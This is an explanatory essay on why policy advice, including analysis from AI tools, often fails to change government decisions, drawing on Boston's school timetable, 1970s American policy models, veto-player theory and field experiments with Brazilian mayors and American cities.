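# From AI policy analysis to real influence: advice, legitimacy and power

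## How advice becomes an outcome, and where it can stop

Policy analysis means setting out what a government could do about a problem and estimating what would follow from each choice. Economists, engineers and civil servants have long done this work, and AI systems now do a growing part of it. Even good analysis may change nothing, because a recommendation has to pass through many people before it takes effect, and most of them can stop it.

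A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote an algorithm to plan school bus routes for Boston's public school district. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, an account of the project, credits the algorithm with cutting the bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017. The team also built a mathematical model that chose start times for every school, taking transport into account. The resulting plan would have saved a further $12 million a year. High school students would have started later, which research links to better results and better health, and the plan aimed to send elementary pupils home by 4 p.m. The Mission Hill Gazette reported in *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018) that the School Committee voted for the policy on 6 December 2017. The district published new times for 105 of its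 125 schools.

CBS News reported in *Boston Schools Cancel New Start Times After Protests* that some elementary schools would have opened about two hours earlier under the new times. One school's start would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15. A petition for delay drew more than 8,000 signatures, and a group of parents planned a demonstration at City Hall. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, dropped the new times on 22 December, sixteen days after the vote approving them.

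In the letter announcing the retreat, Chang still defended the analysis on one point, that the schedule would have helped pupils of all ages academically. He conceded that the disruption to families was larger than the district had intended. The district had held 17 public meetings over 18 months, but one father told the Mission Hill Gazette that the parents he had asked remembered only general survey questions, such as whether they would favour an earlier start, and nothing about the times the district later announced. The bus routes fared better, and the district used the routing algorithm two years in a row.

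### What advisory AI can do

Boston's model did one job, but from here on "advisory AI" means any AI system that analyses options and makes recommendations while a person or body keeps the formal power to decide. By December 2026 such systems can help at every stage of policy work, from framing a problem to assessing a policy already in force. British officials have had access to several since at least 2025. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* describes Redbox, which summarises policy documents, Consult, which sorts the public's responses to consultations, and Parlex, which helps the teams behind a bill plan its passage through Parliament. *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI* (Medaglia, 2025) describes other systems that search existing legislation and help to draft new legislation. In RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?*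 (2025), a language model played a set of stakeholders who criticised a draft strategy against violent crime. The model kept the suggestions that improved the draft overall, then repeated the process with the new version. The result was more detailed and closer to the evidence than what the same model wrote when simply asked for a strategy.

Some systems go further and run a policy simulation, a computer model that estimates the effects a policy would have if a government adopted it. In *WhatIf*, Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) fill a simulated world with many language-model agents. A policymaker can change something while the simulation runs and compare the resulting branches. How far to trust such results is disputed, and *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) warns that simulations can misrepresent the people they stand for.

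The builders of these tools mostly leave the decision to people. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) says that simulations should support decision-makers and never replace them. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Turobov and Coyle (2026) compared four ways of using a language model on 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for choosing among them, so that choice also takes judgement.

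### Six links from analysis to outcome

For a recommendation to have its intended effect, six things have to go right. The analysis must be correct. Someone with the power to decide must hear of it while the matter is still open, and must believe it. That person must also want the result; a minister can accept every figure in a report and still prefer a different outcome. The decision-maker needs the votes or the legal powers to act. Once the decision-maker has adopted the recommendation, which is called uptake, officials and the public still have to carry it out. Boston's timetable passed the vote but failed at this last step, because the public did not accept it. Anyone who thinks the plan undervalued family mornings would say it had already failed at the first step, the analysis.

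It is often hard to tell from outside at which step advice failed. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a British probation reform of 2014 that handed low-risk and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies, which were paid by results. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive and cannot be attributed to a single provider, so the government was paying for something it could not properly measure. Probation staff objected, but the ministry went ahead without a pilot. In 2016 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned that the payment model could not work, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million. Ministers may never have taken in the staff's objection, may not have believed it, or may have wanted the reform regardless, and the outcome would look the same in each case. Some policies never meet an objection. Gilbert, who worked in government, recalls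 positions that four men from the same school put together overnight in a Downing Street room, to be announced in the morning.

Putting numbers on the links makes their combined effect easier to see. The chances below are an illustration and measure no real government.

| Link | Chance that it holds | Overall chance if this link alone became certain |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis is right | 0.8 | 0.036 |
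| The decision-maker hears it | 0.5 | 0.058 |
| The decision-maker believes it | 0.6 | 0.048 |
| The decision-maker wants the result | 0.4 | 0.072 |
| The decision-maker has the votes or powers | 0.5 | 0.058 |
| Officials and the public carry it out | 0.6 | 0.048 |

If the links are independent, the chance that all six hold is the product of the six numbers, about 0.029, or roughly one in thirty-five, even though no single link looks hopeless. Perfect analysis would raise the total only to 0.036, while guaranteeing that the advice is heard would double it to 0.058. As the last column shows, making a link certain divides the total by that link's old chance, so strengthening the weakest link helps most. Six equally strong links would each have to hold about 89% of the time to give even odds overall.

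Being right also differs in kind from the other links, because wrong advice can get through them just as easily. With the chances above, governments would adopt and carry out 36 of 1,000 recommendations, of which 29 would be right and seven wrong. Perfect analysis would correct the seven but would not increase the total. That would still be a real gain, particularly if the seven would have been disasters.

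In practice the stages depend on one another, which can change the total a good deal. A minister who already wants a result looks for analysis that supports it and believes it readily. If everyone who hears and believes the advice also wants what it promises, the fourth link's probability becomes 1 and the total rises from 0.029 to 0.072. Dependence can also lower the total, as when officials expect a public revolt and drop a plan before anyone votes on it. Persistence helps too, since an adviser with three separate chances to reach the minister, each with a probability of one half, has a 0.875 chance of getting through at least once.

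AI tools so far seem to help mainly with the early links. Nesta, a British innovation charity, built an AI tool called Policy Atlas that finds and compares evidence on policies from around the world, and tested it with 40 users at the health department and 10 at the Cabinet Office. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) quotes a research officer for whom the tool saved a great deal of time in finding evidence but none in understanding and weighing it. One user's remark is weak evidence for a general claim, though it fits the tool's purpose. Faster searching makes advice more likely to arrive before the decision is made, but it has no obvious effect on what a minister wants or how many votes the minister has.

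Some of what an adviser needs for the later links may not be in any text a model can read. The Institute for Government gives the example of asking a language model how to get a policy adopted. The model could supply a useful general plan, but it would have little information about which officials and ministers really make the decision, or what they think. A more capable model would have the same gap unless somebody gave it that information or let it find out.

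### How one party influences another

An adviser who wants a city to start its high schools later can go about it in several ways. The mildest is to supply information, such as the estimated saving and the effect on sleep. Persuasion goes further by changing beliefs or choices with reasons and evidence that a person can inspect and reject. Manipulation changes them by deception or by bypassing the person's judgement, for instance by leaving the 7:15 starts out of the summary. An incentive changes what a choice is worth without changing beliefs, as a grant for cities that adopt the plan would do. The probation contracts also relied on incentives, whether or not they succeeded. Coercion secures compliance by force or the threat of a penalty.

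The last way is to be given the decision itself. A school committee could resolve that whatever times the model selects will take effect each September. This is delegated authority, and it can also arise without a resolution. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over what is decided. A committee that approves the model's timetable every year without reading it keeps formal authority but has given up real authority. This habit is called deference, which means acting on advice because of its source, without judging its content.

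An advisory AI, as defined, can use information and persuasion, while whoever employs it controls incentives and penalties. Manipulation is harder to rule out because neither side can always tell it apart from persuasion. Medaglia points to algorithms tuned to hold people's attention, which can steer the public towards some issues and away from others without anyone noticing. The effect of AI persuasion outside experiments is still uncertain.

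Questions of legitimacy arise whichever route an adviser uses. A body has normative legitimacy when it has the right to decide for others, and perceived legitimacy when the people affected accept that it has that right. It can have one without the other, since people may accept a usurper's right to decide or stop accepting that of a properly elected council.

### What counts as using research

The chain describes a recommendation that somebody accepts or rejects. Carol Weiss, a Harvard researcher who studied officials' use of social science from the 1970s on, thought research was seldom used that way. In her account, officials sometimes apply a finding directly to a decision, but more often research slowly changes how they see a problem, so that years later they consider different options. They also often use research to support a choice they have already made. *Using Science as Evidence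 in Public Policy* (National Research Council, 2012) describes these uses and adds another from Weiss's later work, in which a rule requires agencies to follow evidence. This last use was rare. By one estimate, programmes funded on proof of their effectiveness received less than 0.2% of American non-military discretionary spending in 2011.

Direct use needs what Weiss called in 1979 an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". AcaWiki's summary of her article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, lists them, and many match the links above: clear findings that reach the right people in time, that those people understand, and that do not conflict with strong political interests. But there first has to be a well-defined decision that depends at least partly on information, and often there isn't one. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address, Weiss told fellow evaluators that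 they had been writing for a benevolent despot who did not exist. Instead, many offices each take a small step, the steps close off some options, and people recognise the result as a policy only afterwards, so they do not ask for analysis beforehand.

This makes it very hard to establish that advice had no influence. Weiss's *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980) reports interviews with 155 senior officials in American mental health agencies, who were asked whether they consciously used social science research in their work. Only 7% described a specific use. Half described general uses, such as keeping up with the field, and another 10% said yes but could not say how. Another 22% answered "not consciously", many of them adding that what they read probably shaped their thinking, and 11% said never. The share influenced by research could be put at 7%, counting only specific uses, or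 at 89%, counting everyone except those who said never. The interviews cannot show which figure is nearer the truth, because people do not remember where their ideas came from.

Timing also makes influence hard to judge. Notes from a seminar with Weiss, in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, describe DARE, a programme in which police officers taught American schoolchildren to refuse drugs. Randomised evaluations found that pupils who took it were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. School districts kept it anyway, partly because they liked the contact between children and police. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded that the districts had ignored the evidence. But about eight years after the first results, many of the districts that Weiss's team interviewed had cut the programme back or ended it. It is uncertain how much the evaluations contributed to this, because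 teenage drug use had also stopped looking like a crisis.

It is also easy to see influence where there was none, as when an official quotes a study to support a decision already made. Comparing offices that received an analysis with offices that did not would reliably show its influence only if its ideas did not reach the second group, and Weiss found that ideas spread through aides, newspapers and lobby groups. A minister who learns about a new subject by questioning Redbox, an AI tool, may adopt none of its suggestions but still come to understand the problem as it describes it. People who say that AI recommendations leave decisions unchanged have usually observed only that nobody adopted a particular recommendation soon after receiving it.

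### Four views of the gap

Good analysis often has little visible effect, and there are four competing explanations. The first is that political interests decide outcomes, and analysis matters when it serves someone who already wants the result. The second is that analysts lack institutional access, because no standing channel brings their advice to decision-makers in time and in a form they can use. The third is that expertise gives no right to rule, so a public or parliament that rejects good advice may be entitled to do so. The fourth is that the gap between analysis and effect is temporary, because a sufficiently intelligent system would overcome all these obstacles and turn its intelligence into power.

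## The view that political interests decide and analysis serves them

If political interests decide outcomes, governments that fail to act usually do so because the people who would have to agree want different things, and seldom because nobody has worked out what to do. The best evidence for this view predates today's AI. American agencies began using computer models for policy in the 1960s, and researchers followed what happened to the results.

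In *Models in the Policy Process* (1976), Greenberger, Crenson and Crissey examined models of city services, the national economy and the world. They reported a general impression, among those who built the models and those who paid for them, that government use had "fallen short of expectations", most of all in policy. Walker (1981), in a RAND paper also titled *Models in the Policy Process*, thought they would have reached the same conclusion five years later. In the early projects he describes, an analyst met the policymaker at the start, went away to build and run a large model, and returned at the end with a report. By then the problem might have changed, or the policymaker might have forgotten the project, and more often than not the report went unused. Walker blamed this way of working, and he expected matters to improve as analysts worked more closely with officials and officials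 got computers on their desks. Other researchers in the same years gave a more political explanation.

### Why American agencies used models and German ministries did not

In 1977 researchers at a West German national laboratory asked American colleagues for help. They had been building policy models for the federal ministries, with dismal results. Their most technically successful model, BAFPLAN, predicted how many students would take part in the national student aid scheme, but even it got only a lukewarm reception. American agencies routinely used similar models. The Germans were confident theirs were just as good, so they supposed the Americans had found a better way of introducing models.

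King and Kraemer (1992), in *Models, Facts, and the Policy Process*, recall the study that followed, which ran from 1978 to 1981. It covered macroeconomic models, which forecast totals such as national output and inflation, and microsimulation models, which use records of many individual households to work out what each would pay or receive under a changed law. Kraemer and King (1986) explain in *Computer-Based Models for Policy Making* that they chose models federal agencies had used for more than five years. They interviewed the builders, then the users the builders named, then the politicians and analysts the users named, as well as outsiders who knew the models well. They wanted to know whether success came from the agency's surroundings, the organisations involved, the technology or how the builders handed the models over.

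The technology and the handover explained much less about why agencies used models than the Germans had expected. Agencies used them because they were "effective weapons in ideological, partisan, and bureaucratic warfare", which the researchers called "datawars". Good software and energetic sales staff made modelling possible but did not create the demand for it. Where officials and politicians wanted figures badly enough and had no model, agencies paid for a new one.

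Food stamps, which help poor American households buy food, show how the demand for analysis arose. The number of recipients rose sharply in 1974 and 1975, and critics in the press, Congress and the White House budget office used figures to attack the programme. The agency that ran it lacked equally detailed figures to reply with, so it paid for a food stamp component in an existing microsimulation model called MATH. Conservatives on the House Agriculture Committee said that MATH had a liberal bias, and in 1976 the committee built its own simple model to avoid the quarrel. Other bodies acquired the same models as their rivals so that they could check the rivals' figures. Earlier in the decade, welfare analysts had noticed that politicians took far more interest once the charts showed how many people in each congressional district would benefit.

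German ministers also had political quarrels, but the models played no part in them. Technical support for policy came from the central bank and the federal statistics office, whose standing depended on independence from politics. If either took a side, it could lose powerful friends, and if that side then lost, people might start to doubt the models. Both therefore kept out of political fights, so the models were seldom used in the debates where people needed them.

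Kraemer and King studied only models that had succeeded, so they could not check whether the American models that agencies abandoned had also had political backers. If they had, the explanation would be weaker. The German case was not formally part of the study. Their conclusion rests mainly on what the people involved told them, though it does cover two quite different kinds of model and suppliers who sold them in very different ways.

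### Numbers for Congress

Congress used to rely on the president's agencies to estimate what a new law would cost. In 1974 it created the Congressional Budget Office to produce its own estimates, and the office opened the next year. By the time of the National Research Council's *The Search for Useful Information* (1991), the office had 225 staff and prepared more than 1,200 formal cost estimates a year, because the law required one for every bill that a committee sent forward. Few advisers are so sure of being heard, and the office owes this to a rivalry between two branches of government, which fits the datawars account well. It reportedly spent over $1 million on one supplier's economic models and data in 1980, and it adopted the same welfare models as the health department, partly to check the department's estimates.

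Ronald Reagan's election that year strained the arrangement. The leading economic models rested on Keynesian theory, in which government spending and tax cuts work mainly by raising demand, while the new administration believed lower taxes would spur production. The administration's opponents kept producing estimates of the damage its policies would do, and it had no figures to answer them with. Jodie Allen, a senior Labor Department official, said that "some numbers beat no numbers every time". Conservatives brought in models of their own, including one from Claremont in California that economists on both sides soon dismissed as incomplete and naive. The old models stayed in use, though many people had expected them to disappear from the executive branch, because everybody needed to know what the other side was going to claim.

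### The Treasury's tax model

The Treasury's Personal Income Tax Model may have been the most heavily used model in the world for policy analysis. It started from a sample of 50,000 tax returns. Analysts "aged" the sample, adjusting incomes, exemptions and deductions to match forecasts of how the population would change. They then applied a proposed tax law to every return and added up the results, which showed how much revenue the government would gain or lose and who would pay. In 1980 they ran the model nearly 1,500 times, or about six times every working day. Most of the requests came from members of the administration or Congress who wanted to change some part of the tax law.

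According to King and Kraemer, politicians of every kind used modeling mainly to avoid making fools of themselves. A model run could show, for example, that a proposed tax would cost more to collect than it brought in. No politician wants to sponsor such a bill, so the analysis and the politician's interest favored the same decision. This use is easy to overlook because the bill is never introduced.

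The model had less effect when politicians were set on a policy. It correctly forecast that the tax legislation of the Reagan years would reduce revenue, with serious consequences for the deficit, but Congress passed the legislation anyway. Leaders of both parties wanted credit for tax reform and had already agreed that it would happen, so they were arguing only about its form. This is the best single case for the view that interests decide. The forecast came from inside the government, and politicians had been consulting the model for years, so it is hard to blame the outcome on a lack of access.

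Disbelief may have played some part. King and Kraemer point out that the reforms were far larger than any past change the model was based on, which gave politicians a respectable reason to doubt the forecast. They think models are of little use during ideological upheavals and become useful again once a new status quo has settled. If so, simulations have the least influence on the largest decisions, where good forecasts are needed most.

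### When several parties can each say no

A politician who believes the forecast and wants the policy still needs other people's consent. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. For ordinary American laws, the veto players are the House, the Senate and the president, although two-thirds of both chambers can override the president. A change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo, and Tsebelis calls the set of such changes the winset of the status quo. Adding a veto player can shrink this set but cannot enlarge it.

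A made-up school district shows the effect. Its high schools start at 7:30, and each party judges a new time only by how close it is to its favourite. A school committee whose favourite is 8:30 prefers any time between 7:30 and 9:30 to the current one, because both limits are an hour from 8:30. Other parties then gain a veto one at a time.

| Party gaining a veto | Favourite start | Starts it prefers to 7:30 | Starts that all parties so far prefer |
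|---|---|---|---|
| School committee | 8:30 | Between 7:30 and 9:30 | Between 7:30 and 9:30 |
| Mayor | 8:00 | Between 7:30 and 8:30 | Between 7:30 and 8:30 |
| Teachers' union | 8:15 | Between 7:30 and 9:00 | Between 7:30 and 8:30 |
| Parents' council | 7:15 | Between 7:00 and 7:30 | None |

The teachers' union makes no difference because its preferred start time lies between the mayor's and the committee's, so it accepts any change they both accept. Tsebelis would say that the mayor and the committee "absorb" the union. The parents' council makes every change impossible, even though its preferred start time is only fifteen minutes from the current one.

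Perfect forecasts of bus costs and exam results would change the last column only if they changed what somebody wanted, which they might. If evidence about sleep persuaded the mayor to prefer 8:15, the first three parties could agree on anything up to 9:00. The parents' council would still refuse, but an analyst could look for a wider bargain, perhaps a later start combined with free afternoon childcare. AI is well suited to searching through thousands of such packages, but the search will succeed only if some package leaves every veto player better off, and sometimes none does.

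Tsebelis argues that President Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed because the existing system lay between what the president, the House and the Senate wanted. Any large change would have made at least one of them worse off, though small changes remained possible. In Europe, every government in the Council of Ministers could in practice block a decision until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of new laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years, though other changes in Europe at the time may also have contributed. Tsebelis does not assume that change is good, and people who like the present law have reason to welcome the vetoes that protect it.

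### What models change in a political fight

King and Kraemer still saw uses for models. An analyst who builds one has to decide what to include and write those decisions down, so opponents can attack particular assumptions. Two sides that disagree about welfare can at least argue about the same number, such as how many eligible families will apply. Models also make bluffing harder. Small changes to a sound model's inputs change its results only slightly, while tampering with the model to get a convenient answer usually produces absurd answers elsewhere. Opponents are most likely to notice these if they have a copy of the model.

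For the 1977 reform of food stamps, the Agriculture Department spent two years using MATH to estimate the cost and effects of at least 200 versions of the bill. The tables of who would gain and who would lose became more and more detailed, and Congress used them to adjust the law to its own priorities on regions, income limits and incentives to work. Members chose the aims according to their interests, but they could not have told which version served those aims without the tables. Analysis played a similar role in the welfare reform of 1988, when politicians agreed beforehand that the package could cost no more than $3 billion to $3.5 billion and relied especially on cost estimates to decide what would fit.

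The National Research Council, like Weiss, accepted that officials often use analysis to justify earlier decisions. But it considered dismissing policy information as window dressing "completely unfounded". It cited the growing demand for such information and congressional staff who said that members wanted to know what a bill would cost and whom it would help. Growing demand is weak evidence, since datawars would produce it too. The food stamp case is better evidence because the figures affected what went into the law.

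Political use may encourage accuracy, because an analysis is useful in a political fight only if people believe it. Kraemer and King found that officials often avoided models with a reputation for bias in their favour, because they expected opponents to discredit the results. They predicted that demand would disappear for any model that proved no better than guesswork. But a model can keep its reputation for accuracy without much checking. The big commercial models failed to foresee the jump in energy prices in the early 1970s, yet agencies kept using them and did not pay for a thorough test of their forecasts. Congress also almost always received a single figure with no margin of error, because legislators working to a fixed budget wanted numbers that added up.

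Some questions stop being political once predictions are good enough. Engineers can calculate what load a bridge will bear, so legislatures leave the design to them but still argue about whether to build the bridge, where to put it and who should pay. More accurate AI could make politicians willing to hand over more questions, but these arguments would remain because they are mostly about who gains and who loses.

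One weakness of the view that interests decide is that almost any outcome can seem to confirm it. If politicians ignore a forecast, supporters of the view can say it went against their interests, and if politicians follow it, supporters can say they already wanted the result. Field experiments that give evidence to some officials and withhold it from others test the view more fairly, because the two groups want the same things on average.

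### Cheap analysis for every side

The models of the 1970s were expensive. The health department apparently used $1 million of computer time on a single model in 1977, and an agency needed about two years of staff training before it could run MATH on its own. Not every group with a stake in a policy could afford that. AI has made some kinds of analysis very cheap. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the British government's figures for its Consult tool. During a review of the water industry, the tool grouped more than 50,000 responses by theme in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the work. Sorting responses is much easier than forecasting tax revenue, but it used to take officials a long time.

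If the datawars account is right, cheaper analysis will give every side more of it without much changing who wins. Kraemer and King observed that figures help a side most when its rivals have none, which gives those rivals a strong reason to get their own. Groups that could never afford an analyst should gain most. King and Kraemer would have welcomed that, since they urged modellers to help any legitimate position that had no model to support it.

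Lobbyists have started to use AI. In 2023 Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, two Harvard-affiliated technologists, warned that lobbyists would apply it to legislation, probably starting with tax and regulation, but neither had yet seen a firm do so (The Washington Times, 2023). In *AI in lobbying*, Cnockaert (2026) found that Canadian lobbyists liked the time AI saved them but insisted that it could not replace strategy or relationships. Lobbyists have an obvious interest in saying so, but it is also what one would expect if access and votes are scarcer than analysis.

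Politicians also turn to AI for help with goals they have already chosen. McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, reports that Virginia's governor had already set a target of reducing regulation by a third when he ordered state agencies to use an AI tool to help find the cuts. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who uses chatbots regularly, told McQue that legislators are often building a case for something they want to pass. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user will then give them one-sided support.

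The clearest partisan example comes from the United States Congress. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so a large enough minority can block them. A procedure called reconciliation lets budget legislation avoid this threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Byrd Rule* (2025) describes the rule that keeps "extraneous" matter out of such bills. The Senate parliamentarian, an unelected official, advises on what the rule excludes, and in 2025 she ruled against several Republican policies. The Republican Study Committee, a group of House conservatives, then developed an AI tool called the Byrd Bot, trained on thousands of documents about the rule. In January 2026 the committee used the tool to help prepare a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. According to a summary of the plan in Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to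 Craft Budget Plan* (2026), the tool would help to "preempt Democrat challenges".

Jodey Arrington, who chairs the House Budget Committee, told Deseret News (2026) that the tool would help Republicans anticipate the parliamentarian's objections or "litigate" them. But it could do little to win votes for a bill. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that there was no consensus on one and that a one-seat majority meant everyone had to come together. That narrow majority made almost every House Republican a veto player, in Tsebelis's terms.

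A better reading of the rule probably wouldn't settle the quarrel over who applies it, either. Some Democrats wanted to fire or overrule the same parliamentarian in 2021, when she removed a minimum wage increase from their own bill. By June 2026 she was being blamed again, as Roll Call's *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again* (2026) reported. The German statistics office had feared this kind of treatment.

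Less ambitious uses have spread in both parties. A Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he uses Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) describes a Democratic aide who built a bot that follows events on the House floor.

Draft laws were plentiful before drafting with AI became routine. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* gives figures from the lawyers who prepare bills for House members. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024, they prepared 30,494 bills, and members introduced 10,564. Staff and outside groups now send in text written with Claude and ChatGPT, and an adviser to the office said that correcting it takes longer than writing the bill from scratch. Requests grew by only 5.7% over the first 13 months of the present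 Congress compared with the one before, so AI seems so far to have added more to the work on each draft than to the number of drafts. Nobody has identified a bill written entirely by AI that reached a vote in either chamber.

Whether AI analysis will constrain arguments as the old models did depends largely on its form. If an AI system builds a simulation with visible code and data, opponents can change an assumption and rerun it. They can test much less in a few confident paragraphs from a chatbot, and the same chatbot may support the other side when that side asks. Fagan (2020) writes in *Information Wars* that for much of modern history both American parties relied on the same universities, non-partisan think tanks and government agencies. If each party now has its own AI produce the analysis it wants, there could be far more figures but fewer that both sides accept.

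Senate offices can use chatbots but are not authorised to use more advanced AI tools, according to McDaniel (2026) in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*. That restriction does not apply to the lobbyists who visit them, so the two sides are also unequally equipped.

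## The view that good advice fails for lack of access and routine

Many policy questions never become a fight between parties. A mayor who wants to collect more property tax, for example, often has no organised opponent and would welcome a cheap method that works. On the second view of the gap, good advice on such questions fails for lack of institutional access rather than because of politics. The people in charge never hear of it, or they hear after the budget is settled, or they like it but nobody has the job of acting on it.

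Economists working in Brazil tested how much difference information alone can make by offering evidence to randomly chosen mayors and comparing them with the rest.

### Brazilian mayors and the reminder letter

Brazil's 5,570 municipalities elect their mayors directly, and mayors have considerable power over local policy. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) report two experiments they ran with the national confederation of municipalities, covering 2,150 municipalities in total.

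In the first, they asked whether officials want research and believe it. The 764 officials, mostly mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. Each could then bid for the result of a real evaluation from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States, using tickets in a lottery for a trip abroad. Nearly all bid something, and the average bid was worth roughly $36.

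Officials who saw a result moved their estimates, on average, a little over a third of the way towards it. Someone who had expected a gain of 0.50 standard deviations, a common unit for test scores, and then read that the gain was 0.20 would typically end up at about 0.39. About a quarter did not change their estimates at all, though the coarse answer scale may account for some of these. The economists found no sign that officials gave less weight to results that contradicted their earlier beliefs.

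The officials were less good at judging how much a study should count. They gave larger studies more weight, but not nearly enough. If a study gets weight *w* and the official's earlier belief gets 1 − *w*, under standard assumptions the ratio *w*/(1 − *w*) should grow in proportion to the number of people studied. The Colombian study was 10.9 times as large as the Jamaican one, but the officials' ratio for it was only 1.8 times as large.

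The second experiment tested whether research findings would change policy. Late in 2016 the confederation held a convention for mayors about to start a four-year term. The economists randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors of small and medium-sized towns who already planned to attend, and invited them to an extra 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A Brazilian instructor presented several trials of letters that remind people to pay their taxes. One trial, in Peru, found that a simple reminder raised compliance by 10%, and that adding a line saying most people pay on time raised it by 20%. Each mayor left with a short printed summary.

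Interviewers who did not know which mayors the team had invited phoned the towns 15 to 24 months later. Among towns whose mayors were not invited, 32% were using reminders. Attending the session raised the chance that a town used them by 10 percentage points, or about a third.

This is the effect of attending, and only 38% of the invited mayors came. Keener mayors may have been more likely to come, so comparing them with those who stayed away would have been misleading. The economists therefore compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and scaled the difference up to allow for the invited mayors who never heard the talk. The invitation alone must have raised the use of reminders by only about four points. The estimate for attending is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to about 21.

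Some details make the result more believable. Finance officials, who had less reason than their mayors to please the researchers, reported almost the same increase. The session had no effect on practices it did not recommend, such as buying supplies online. Mayors who could not stand for re-election seemed as ready to adopt the letters as the rest, though there were too few of them to be sure. Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation from the same trusted hosts might have worked equally well without any evidence. They also leave unexplained why mayors, if they value such findings, had not looked them up.

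### American cities and their own experiments

The American cities in the other study already had the evidence, because they had produced it themselves. From 2015 to 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies psychology to public services, helped city departments test "nudges". These were small changes to letters, postcards and emails, such as a clearer notice about an unpaid traffic fine. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) examines what happened after 73 of these trials in 30 cities.

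Conditions for adoption were very good. City staff had helped to write the messages, and lawyers and press officers had cleared them. The share of people who paid, registered or applied as the city wanted rose by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%. Each city received a short plain-language report and a presentation. The researchers then spent a year, starting in March 2021, asking every department whether it had used the tested message since the trial.

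Cities had adopted 20 of the 73 changes, or 27%. How well a change had worked made little difference. Cities adopted 25% of the changes that had no effect or did harm, 25% of those with a positive but statistically insignificant result, and 30% of those with a significant benefit. They adopted changes with larger effects somewhat more often, from 17% in the bottom third to 38% in the top third, but with so few trials this difference could be due to chance.

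Whether the city had been sending the message before the trial mattered far more. Cities kept the new version in 14 of 21 cases (67%) when the trial altered an existing message, but in 6 of 52 (12%) when it introduced a message the city had never sent. The researchers had asked 118 people, most of them academics or nudge specialists, to predict this gap, and their average guess was 11 percentage points, compared with an actual gap of 55.

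Among the trials of existing messages, cities adopted 90% of the significant successes and 45% of the rest. The numbers below combine those rates with the counts in a brief of the same title by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024).

| Changes adopted | Significant benefit | No significant benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Existing message altered | 9 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
| New message introduced | 1 of 23 | 5 of 29 |
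| All trials | 10 of 33 | 10 of 40 |

Evidence looks almost irrelevant in the bottom row because most of the clear successes were new messages, which cities hardly ever continued. Officials seem to have cared which version worked when a letter was going out anyway, though the groups are small. The researchers estimate that the cities got about a third of the improvement they would have had from adopting every change that helped.

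DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. A city has to decide whether to send a message, and then what it should say. For an annual tax notice, the city made the first decision years ago and already has staff, a mailing list and a date in place. A new message has none of these once the trial ends. When cities failed to adopt a new message, they sent nothing, rather than a message with different wording.

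Cost does not explain the gap, since it was just as wide for online messages, which are almost free to send. The gap also remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city, so differences in how well cities are run cannot fully explain it. The researchers asked city officials what would help most. The most common answer was for leaders to make adoption a priority, while stronger evidence and reminders came last. One official explained that if managers do not expect this kind of work from an employee, "it falls off their priority list".

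However, nobody assigned trials to new or existing messages at random, so the two groups may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. For example, a department may already write to people about the things it cares about most. After the researchers allowed for policy area, staff seniority and several other differences, the gap was still about 60 points.

### Why the two results do not conflict

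The two studies are compatible, although one seems to show that evidence changes policy and the other that it does not. The Brazilian figure of 10 points is how much the information increased the use of reminders, compared with mayors who lacked it. The American figure of 27% is the share of ideas that were kept when everyone involved had the information. Information can make a town more likely to adopt a policy even when most towns still don't adopt it. In Brazil, about 58% of the mayors who attended the talk were still not using reminders afterwards, assuming they would otherwise have used them at the same rate as the uninvited group.

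The Brazilian session fixed a problem early in the chain from analysis to outcome by getting the advice heard and believed. The American cities didn't have that problem, but they lost most of their successes later, when no one was responsible for the next mailing. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalyzed the Brazilian data and found signs of the same pattern, because the session appeared to have a much larger effect on towns that already sent some kind of reminder letter. Their estimate is imprecise, and another model fits the data about as well.

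Both results count against the strong view that interests decide everything. If mayors already knew what served their interests, a 45-minute talk should have changed nothing. Since the cities had settled legal and political objections before each trial began, opposition cannot easily explain why 22 of 23 clearly successful new messages fell out of use.

A weaker version of the claim still holds. The mayors had told the researchers beforehand that they wanted more tax revenue, so the session showed them how to get it rather than persuading them to want something else. The officials' complaint that leaders gave adoption no priority may also have been a polite way of saying that the leaders did not much care. Outsiders cannot tell inertia from weak interest just by watching. One way to separate them would be to give a random half of successful trials a named employee and a date for the next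 mailing. If most of those were adopted, the leaders' lack of enthusiasm was not the main obstacle.

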